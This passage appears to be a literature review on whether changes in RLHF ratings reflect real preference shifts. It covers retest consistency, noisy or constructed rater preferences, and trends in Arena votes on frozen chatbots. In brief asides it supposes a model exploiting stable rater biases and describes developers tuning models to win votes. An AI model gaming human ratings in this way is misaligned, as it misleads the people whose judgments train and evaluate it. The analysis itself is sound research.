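Standard RLHF relies on an assumption under which a change in ratings always counts as a change in preferences. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual method treats departures from a rater's true preferences as uniform random noise and makes no allowance for systematic bias. Suppose the company fits such a model to the December votes and uses the real accuracy gap of 1. To fit a 60 percent share, w must be 1.405, even if users' values never changed and the answers only hid their errors. The company would then train its chatbot to be warmer still. Armstrong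 and Mindermann describe a similar mistake in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and infers from the sales that they really like the products.

A good fit to the data would not reveal the company's error. Economists often make their models solvable by assuming that they know the value of one option in each situation. Rawat and Rust note that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly while its estimates of what people want are false, and its predictions may fail when conditions change.

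Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that this could work better than relying on a wrong assumption, but that the harm from the approximations it required outweighed the benefit. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases. Even then, the results depend heavily on the choice of model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still working out how to get what they want. With a weak assumption about how they learn, researchers can infer only their favourite action in each situation. Stronger assumptions let researchers infer more, but the paper notes that a common one doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning.

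The company could ask users why they voted as they did. Their answers would be useful evidence, but the company would have to assume that users know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people partly construct their preferences. If so, some users may have had no settled w until someone asked them to vote.

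### Data that can separate the explanations

To narrow down the cause, the company can collect data that the competing explanations predict differently. It could have users vote again in December on January's pair of answers, which is the idea behind anchor items. It could also fact-check the December answers and show users the errors before they vote. In the worked example, these two tests separate four explanations that all predict the warm answer will win 60 percent of the ordinary December votes. The table gives the share each explanation predicts for the warm answer in each test.

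| What changed by December | January's pair, rated again | December's pair, with errors pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Users give more weight to warmth | 60% | 60% |
| New warm answers hide their errors | 40% | 40% |
| New warm answers are more accurate | 40% | 60% |
| Users overlook more errors than they used to | 60% | 40% |

Real results would be less clear because several of these changes can happen at once. The test in which users are told about errors also assumes that they take in the corrections and that hearing them doesn't change how they feel about warmth.

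Judging old outputs again matters even for a company with careful, trained reviewers. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied human ratings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the agent's progress seemed to level off. The new reviewer and an existing one had scored recordings from the same batches, so Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference between them at 0.79 standard deviations. After correcting for it, they found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

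That correction works only if each reviewer's strictness stays the same over time. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a score is the agent's reliability plus a term for the reviewer's strictness, plus noise. If all the reviewers became stricter by the same amount, their scores would fall just as they would if the agent had got worse. Having them score some of the March recordings again in August would show whether their strictness had changed.

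A deliberate intervention can also supply known facts. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row, as long as the user starts out confident enough in it. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can't detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because a forced failure looks the same to that user as to anyone else. A company could try a milder version by planting known errors in answers that it shows to paid raters.

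Re-rating and fact-checking can't distinguish a value shift from a norm formed through use, because either explanation would put the company in the top row of the table. Comparing people with different amounts of chatbot use can help. If the weight on warmth rose just as much among people who have barely used a chatbot, their own use can't be the reason. If it rose only among heavy users, the chatbot may have changed them, or people who already liked warmth may have been more likely to keep using it. Randomly assigning people to use a warm or a plain chatbot for some months would separate those two possibilities. If the experiment showed that use had raised the weight on warmth, the company would still have to tell users this and ask whether they endorse the change.

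## How consistent people are when asked the same question again

Suppose the company shows its January pair of answers to the same users in December, and 30 percent of them choose differently. Many of those users might also have switched if the company had asked them again after three days, so the 30 percent may overstate how much people's values have changed. Researchers therefore need to know the test-retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same judgment on the same item when asked twice. In the available studies, people almost always repeat an easy choice, but they reverse or abandon up to about a third of their harder ones within days.

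### Kidney choices repeated within two weeks

The most detailed evidence comes from the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues. In each session, participants decided 60 times which of two patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

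Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and all five took a little over eight days on average.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated a person's *response stability*, the share of times the person picked their more frequent choice of patient. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. The lowest possible value is 50 percent. On average, people went against their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

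These figures understate how often two answers differ. If a person picks A 80 percent of the time, the probability that two of their choices match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A person who picks their usual answer 94 percent of the time gives matching answers 89 percent of the time. The conversion is rough because it assumes everyone is equally consistent and each choice is independent of the last.

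People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern from earlier, smaller studies, one analysing 19 people and the other 52, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the 52-person study, stability was about 99 percent for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent for three pairs that divided the participants. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

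Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. On the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds otherwise. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Reversals were more common when a person's other choices implied similar priority for the two patients.

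The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern even for someone whose values never change. Under the formula, the person chooses the higher-scoring patient 99 percent of the time when the scores differ by 4.6, but only 86 percent of the time when they differ by 1.8. A reversal between patients with similar scores is therefore weak evidence that the person's values have changed.

### Chatbot answers judged again after three days

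Few studies have repeated this test with AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one of the answers drew on stored memories about the person. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

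We would expect that level of agreement from people who are 80 percent stable, which matches the least stable of the kidney choices. Some of the other 24 comparisons may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer that the two were about the same. With 75 comparisons, the figure has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction, and probably more because only ten people made the comparisons.

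Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for "slightly better". The difference makes sense if slight preferences are close calls, but it could be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. Developers who record which answer people preferred, but not how strongly, lose this clue about which judgments people would repeat.

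### Whether the way people decide changes too

Someone can reverse a few close calls while deciding in the same way as before. They can also keep giving the same answers to six pairs while changing how they weigh the facts. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, which estimated how much each fact counted. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated the *model stability*:

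$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here p_obs is the share of pairs for which both models choose the same patient, and p_exp is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 80 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Two models fitted to so few choices will differ somewhat even if the person follows a fixed rule. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule and fitted a model to each simulated session. In their larger study, models of the simulated sessions agreed on 89 percent of pairs, while models of real people's sessions agreed on 83 percent. So 11 of the 17 points of disagreement would have appeared even if people had followed a fixed rule. Some of the remaining 6 points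 may come from people wavering over close calls, which the simulated rule never does.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants into four groups, using the median of each measure as the cutoff. About half the people therefore count as unstable on each one, no matter how stable the sample was overall.

| Group | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | They relied increasingly on the fact they found most important |
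| Stable answers, changing models | 49 | They simplified in the same way, from a more complicated start |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | They weighed many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable answers, changing models | 153 | They weighed many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The researchers then trained a neural network on 80 percent of each person's choices and used it to predict the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on half of everyone's choices. Much of this is unsurprising, because no method can predict erratic choices well.

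The least stable group's errors also grew with time since training in three of four tests. Constant random error wouldn't produce that increase, so either the way these people made decisions had changed or they had become more erratic as the experiment went on.

### Fatigue or a considered change

Two of the groups came to rely on fewer facts, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may get tired and save effort by considering only the facts that matter most to them, or they may begin with a complicated view and simplify it as they work out what they think. An AI system should ignore the simplification if it came from tiredness, but follow it if it reflects a considered view.

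We can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right. A participant might at first weigh waiting time, dependants and years of life gained, but by the last session always pick whoever would gain the most years. That participant could be exhausted, or could have become convinced that years gained matter most. The people who kept using many facts may not have formed a settled view yet, or they may think that decisions this serious deserve fresh thought each time.

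Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, but the reasons people report are also imperfect evidence. At the end of the kidney experiment, participants scored how much each fact had influenced them, and those with stable answers tended to name more facts than their choices seemed to depend on.

An experiment with chatbot answers gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two answers in each of 20 comparisons. In four of these, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They didn't point out the mistake in 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

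Many participants defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's name, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment was partly a test of memory, since the page showed only one answer and did not say whether it had been on the left or the right. Some people may have noticed the swaps without objecting, since 40 percent showed some awareness of them during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu didn't ask people to choose again between the original pair, so the 91 percent doesn't measure how many would have kept their preference. Even with these limits, a company that asks users to explain their votes may receive reasons that played no part in their decisions.

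### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Some ratings may be inconsistent because the rater has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish four types of response, two of which come from research on surveys and decision-making.

A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard such answers or give them less weight.

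People with a **constructed preference** form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent mortality rate. Their answers partly reflect what they care about, but may change in another context.

The other two types are measurement artifacts, where the rater misreads the task or the output, and genuine preferences. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, and to fit the person's behaviour and related views.

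Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, for examples of inconsistent scoring. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, reply and model were all the same in 44 of these pairs. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

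One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In a third case, a rater gave 47 and 1 to the same chatbot reply, which merely repeated the user's words. The researchers attributed the difference to careless reading.

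All 44 cases were included because their scores were inconsistent, so we can't use the share labeled non-attitudes (25 cases, or 57 percent) to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM or in ratings generally. The labels are also interpretations. The researchers inferred that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they labeled all the inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Since people scored PRISM's replies within conversations, some of the variation may also reflect earlier messages.

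Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. However, no one in this analysis rated the same prompt twice. The researchers counted raters as inconsistent if their scores within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with a random selection of their scores. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations could look inconsistent by this measure.

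The simulation drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. So the choice of raters can matter a great deal when each item has only a few. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others would make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

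### Errors that may not average out

If people change their answers at random, the changes largely cancel out in a big enough sample. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that difficult working conditions cause errors that would not cancel out, because they alter annotators' mood, attention and emotional control, and so which answers they prefer. After weeks of reading about abuse and self-harm, for instance, annotators may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice.

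If a fraction f of judgments come from people in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by fδ. If f is 20 percent and δ is 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points, and hiring more people does not reduce it.

Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If annotators work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between judgments within a group, the effective number of independent annotators is the actual number divided by

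$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

For 1,000 people in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is only about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and they note that the correlation among RLHF annotators is unknown.

The hypothesis mainly predicts that annotators' taste for unconditional reassurance grows with their exposure to distressing material. It is proposed without a claim of direct evidence. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Testing the prediction would require records that only developers and their vendors hold. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

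Outsiders could run a more limited audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would give a model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety cases, and collect at least five responses to each. They would measure how early and how strongly the model reassures the user. They expect the pattern to be strongest on prompts about distress and weak on neutral ones.

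The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether these measures work. The pilot couldn't show that annotators' distress caused a reassuring style, since a developer may have chosen that style deliberately. A controlled experiment could compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, but it would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

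### The smallest change worth explaining

To find out whether preferences have shifted, the company should look at the net change in votes rather than how many people switched. Suppose 1,000 users judge the same pair in January and December, and 320 switch, the same proportion that failed to repeat their choice in the three-day test. If 160 switch to the warm answer and 160 switch away from it, its share of the vote hasn't changed.

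If switches in either direction are equally likely, the change in the share will stay within the following range about 95 percent of the time, where d is the proportion of people who switch and n is the number of people:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When a third of people switch answers, the limit is about 3.5 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 11 points with 100. For an easy choice on which only 2 percent switch, the limit with 1,000 people is about 1 point. With 1,000 people, a 2-point change would therefore need explaining on the easy choice but not on the close one. The warm answer's rise from 40 to 60 percent in the earlier example would exceed all three limits.

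This calculation covers only random switching. A stressful week or a change in workload could push many raters in the same direction for a short time. The company could check for this by repeating some items after a few days in both January and December. If 32 percent of people switch within three days and 33 percent switch over eleven months, individual judgments show little sign of drift. If 45 percent switch over the eleven months, everyday wavering probably doesn't explain all of the switching.

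Such checks are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5 percent repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which may be too few to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a person whose true agreement is 68 percent is about 20 points, so the company couldn't reliably tell that person from someone guessing at random.

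A rater can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, for example by always mistaking length for thoroughness or by understanding "helpful" differently from everyone else. Retests can therefore rule out noise as the cause of a change in ratings, but they can't show whether a model is exploiting a stable bias.

The existing figures also cover days, while the company is interested in a year. People may remember their answers over a few days, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports one of the few longer retests. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then repeated the work between five weeks and ten months later. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert scored 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. This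 was one person interpreting ancient texts, so the numbers don't apply to chatbot ratings, but they suggest that over several months the same reader can stay fairly consistent on one part of a task and not on another.

Most of the repeated choices were also hypothetical. The kidney participants were laypeople comparing short lists of facts, and no patient's treatment depended on their choices. People who judge chatbot answers have to read whole texts and decide which features matter, which may make them less consistent, though they may be more consistent when they need the answer. Returning voters on Arena have made real comparisons over much longer periods, but they type their own prompts, so they rarely judge the same question twice.

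## Votes on unchanged chatbots over time

Retests after a few days show how much people's ratings vary, but the company needs to know whether its users' standards changed over a year. Arena provides the largest public record for checking this, because visitors judged many of the same unchanged models month after month. Chen and colleagues used Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to test why people were increasingly rejecting both answers.

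### A million votes on frozen models

LMSYS, which ran Arena at the time, published a log of the site's votes up to 14 August 2024. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, a code for the voter, the language of the prompt, and the lengths of the prompt and answers. Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023 onward, two days after Arena added the "both are bad" button, and kept only those in which both models were frozen, such as gpt-4-0314 and llama-2-70b-chat. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The votes were blind, so voters could not simply go by reputation.

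Visitors typed their own prompts, so the answers varied even though the models did not change. These votes are therefore not repeated ratings of anchor items.

In the threshold model, a voter rejects both answers if neither seems to reach the threshold r. Rejections can therefore rise because r has risen or because the answers seem worse. For instance, a voter with a threshold of 5.5 accepts the better of two answers that look like a 6 and a 5, but rejects both if they look like a 5 and a 4. The answers may seem worse because the voter reads more closely and notices more flaws, or they may really be worse because the prompt was harder. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if they have a higher threshold or read more closely. They then test whether worse answers could explain the results instead.

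### Comparing each pair with itself

The overall rejection rate can mislead when the mix of models changes. Suppose voters reject both answers 30 percent of the time for a weak pair of models and 10 percent for a strong pair. A year later, those rates have risen to 35 and 15 percent. If the weak pair's share of the votes has fallen from 80 to 20 percent, the overall rejection rate drops from 26 to 19 percent, even though voters became harsher towards both pairs.

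Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a regression that gives each pair of models its own baseline, called a fixed effect. The baseline accounts for anything constant about the two models, including their quality. The regression then estimates how votes on each pair change from that baseline over the months and averages these changes, giving more weight to pairs with many votes over a long period.

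When the same two frozen models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 percent. The standard error, which allows for events that affect everyone's votes in a particular week, was 0.18 points. The ordinary inconsistency seen in retests would not shift so many votes in one direction.

The rise also appears without a regression. Voters judged fourteen pairs at least 50 times in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent.

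Multiplying the monthly rise of 1.71 points by fifteen would exaggerate the total change, because 92 percent of the votes date from 2024, when the rise was faster. Estimated month by month, rejections of the same pairs were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. These estimates still combine many short records, because half the votes are on pairs that appeared together for about two months or less. For the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, mostly older open models, rejections rose 1.10 points a month.

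Arena's overall figures barely changed because improvements in the models roughly offset harsher voting. Across all models, voters rejected both answers 19.4 percent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 should score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023.

The company's thumbs-up votes are absolute judgments too. If its users resemble Arena's voters, they would have approved of an unchanged chatbot less often as the year went on, so the rise from 70 to 80 percent would understate how much more they liked the new answers than the old ones.

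### Which of the two answers voters preferred

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5 percent, and that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Chen and colleagues define the stronger model as the one with the higher Bradley–Terry score over the whole period. Over the 7.4 months, rejections rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of wins could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction, given the margin of error.

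The threshold model does not guarantee this result, because the comparisons that drop out could differ from those that remain. Chen and colleagues predicted it from older psychological research, which suggests that people can compare two things in front of them without using a remembered standard. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell to 9.4 points below its starting level during the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

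A flat share also does not prove that tastes were stable. If voters came to care more about warmth but the stronger models were no warmer than the weaker ones, the share would not move. Opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out and leave the share flat too.

A rise in rejections can change a ranking's scores even if no one changes which answer they prefer. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a tie or a rejection as half a win for each model. Suppose model A wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 30 percent of all votes are ties or rejections, A leads by about 83 points on the chess-style scale. If that share rises to 44 percent, the lead shrinks to about 66 points.

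### Returning voters and newcomers

To check whether a changing pool of voters explained the harsher votes, Chen and colleagues followed the voter codes in the log.

| Comparison, on the same frozen pairs | Votes | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1,260,967 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 365,074 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
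| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 11,642 | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 344,524 | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The returning voters became harsher about as fast as everyone else, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain the trend. Returning voters were 6 percent of the voters but cast 29 percent of the votes. Practice on the site explains part of the change. After adjusting for the number of earlier votes, the rise within the same voter is 1.50 points a month.

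Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. By August 2024, a newcomer's first vote on a given pair of chatbots was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. These people had no earlier votes on record, which suggests that something outside Arena had raised their standards.

LMSYS derived the voter codes from network addresses. People in one office or university may share an address, and one person may vote from several. Some "same voter" comparisons may therefore involve different people, and some apparent newcomers may be regular visitors on a new connection. This makes it harder to tell whether individual voters changed or the pool of voters did, but it doesn't cast doubt on the overall rise.

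### Whether the answers got worse

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty, such as whether it required specialist knowledge. With these controls, the monthly rise barely changed, at 1.63 points. It was 1.30 points for easy English prompts with no follow-up, and at least 1.52 points in each of the seven most common languages.

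These controls are fairly crude. The log contains no prompt text, and the tags would not distinguish a request for a short poem from a request for a long one in a strict metre. Chen and colleagues estimate that unmeasured differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. To get that figure, they assume that even a complete description of the prompts would explain very little about how people vote. Under the assumption that it would explain more, the rise shrinks to about 1 point a month.

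Comparing votes on identical prompts would be a better test. The log marks some prompts as recurring often, and for these the estimated rise is 1.61 points a month. But the margin of error includes zero, and the log doesn't show which of these prompts are identical.

Even a frozen model can give different answers if its host changes the hidden instructions or the length limit. Such changes often affect answer length, so Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for trends in it. Only 8 passed their test for stability. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, for instance, grew by 5.9 percent a month although its weights were fixed. Rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month when both models had stable answer lengths, and by 1.41 points a month for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots.

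Arena's public code also records 56 changes to the voting page during the study, eleven of them large. Chen and colleagues measured only the trends between changes, to exclude any sudden jump caused by a new layout. Rejections rose 2.61 points a month between the large changes and 1.03 points a month between changes of any size. They jumped no more at the large changes than on arbitrary dates chosen for comparison.

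One jump stood out on 7 August 2024, when rejections of pairs of unchanged chatbots rose by 8.7 points as a new top-rated model arrived and traffic surged. Without that final week, the monthly rise is 1.56 points.

The estimate ranges from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across all 28 versions of the analysis, so the direction of the change looks secure, but its speed is less certain. The biggest remaining doubt is about the prompts.

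### Higher standards or closer reading

If the voters did change, we can't tell from these votes whether they expected more or read more closely, because in the threshold model, raising r by one point has the same effect as lowering both perceived qualities by one point. The difference matters to the company because users who expect more may have acquired new values or norms, while users who read more closely may want what they always wanted but now notice mistakes they used to overlook. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two.

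The unchanged models could not have learned new ways to exploit voters, because nobody was training them. But voters may have learned to discount flattery or padding that swayed them at first.

The cause of the change is also unclear. Chen and colleagues favour adaptation-level theory, in which people judge things against a standard formed from their past experience. As people get used to better chatbots, the same answer seems worse. The harsher first votes of newcomers fit this theory, since newcomers may have used better chatbots elsewhere, but the log doesn't record whether they had. The average rating of Arena's models also rose almost in a straight line over the period (correlation with time 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily could explain the votes equally well. Press coverage, familiarity with AI and the ambition of people's requests are all candidates.

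A single encounter with a better model seems to have little effect. Chen and colleagues found that voters did not become harsher right after meeting a strong model, which they could test because Arena chose the models at random. The arrival of new top-rated models had no consistent effect either. Rejections rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo did. A slow change in standards could produce this pattern, but so could a cause unrelated to better models.

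Arena's voters are also people who chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly, or hardly at all.

### Separating style from the rest of an answer

To find out whether people's tastes have changed, researchers need to know which features of an answer win votes, and whether those features count for more than they used to. Arena's *style control* can estimate this for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

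$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

P is the probability that A beats B, and s_A and s_B are the models' scores. Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ, called a style coefficient, shows how strongly that feature affects the vote. The features are length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, then rescaled to be comparable with the other features, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

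Length had a coefficient of 0.249 in 2024, and none of the other features exceeded 0.031. Between two otherwise equal models, an answer longer by one standard deviation on this scale wins about 56 percent of the votes. Once the regression accounted for style, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Researchers can look for a change in taste by fitting the coefficients separately for each period. If the length coefficient rose, voters would be rewarding length more than before. They might value fuller answers more, longer answers might have become more useful, or padding might have become harder to recognise. The coefficient combines these possible causes, as with the company's votes on warmth.

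The length coefficient can also depend on which chatbots are being compared. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, visitors compared the chatbots in blind votes, and the agents used those votes to train new versions. The coefficient was 0.169 for the first set of chatbots and 0.394 for the second, about a week later. People's tastes are unlikely to have changed that fast. The difference may come from changes in the chatbots, including one whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. It may also be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

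### Arena's analysis of July 2025

In July 2025 Arena, by then called LMArena, examined votes from 17 April to 25 July of that year. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, which is some evidence against a large change in how much people reward length and formatting. However, the models on the site were changing, and the four style features do not cover warmth, flattery or agreement, which matter most for the hypothetical chatbot.

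Models' scores changed over time. To compare them across periods, LMArena fixed the score of one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and measured the others against it. LMArena identifies a new interface as a major cause of the changes, though a shift in what people prefer could also move the scores.

The new interface, launched on 27 May 2025, let people continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then answered the next message, and both received the winning answer as part of the conversation. If the voter had called a tie or rejected both answers, each new model continued from the earlier answer on its side. LMArena calls a vote's place in a session its *evaluation order*. About 70 percent of votes came first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

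Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. So they may have lost votes partly because they were continuing conversations that other models had started. On a chart of scores over time, this could easily have looked as if voters had come to like Gemini less.

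The analysis contains another false trend, an apparent sharp fall in the share of prompts that asked models to follow detailed instructions. It appeared because LMArena had switched to a stricter AI model for sorting prompts into categories. The new model missed more of the relevant prompts and mislabelled far fewer of the others.

### Changing prompts, retired models and tuning

Even established leaderboard scores compare models that people tested at different times and with different questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this makes the rankings unreliable. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They found that Russian prompts grew from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. Chinese prompts rose to 16.4 percent in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell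 to 6.2 percent by January 2025.

Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues report that it had cut 205 of 243 public models to almost no votes without announcing it. In their simulation, one model beat another in 90 percent of contests on one kind of task but only 20 percent on a second kind. When the simulated users moved from the first kind to the second, removing the other model halfway through changed the final ranking, because the remaining votes reflected only the older tasks.

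Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they compare each pair of models only with itself, while both are on the site. A company that compares two models through shared opponents has to rely more heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula understates the differences between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the votes that picked a winner, but the formula predicted 60.3 percent from their results against other models. The company could therefore underestimate how strongly people prefer December's chatbot to January's if it never shows them side by side. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard.

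Some changes in votes come from developers' efforts to win them. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's 2025 launch. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. In one test, two identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that this gap was within the margin of error. It puts the advantage from 50 such tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

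Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on data that was 0, 30 or 70 percent Arena conversations. On a set of Arena prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objects that an AI judge decided these contests, not human voters. The experiment shows that a model can improve on Arena-style questions without becoming more capable in general, but it didn't measure how much people would have liked the answers.

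Arena said Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such tuning can't directly explain why people judged unchanged models more harshly, but voters who get used to answers designed to please them may find older models' answers disappointing.

### The record after August 2024

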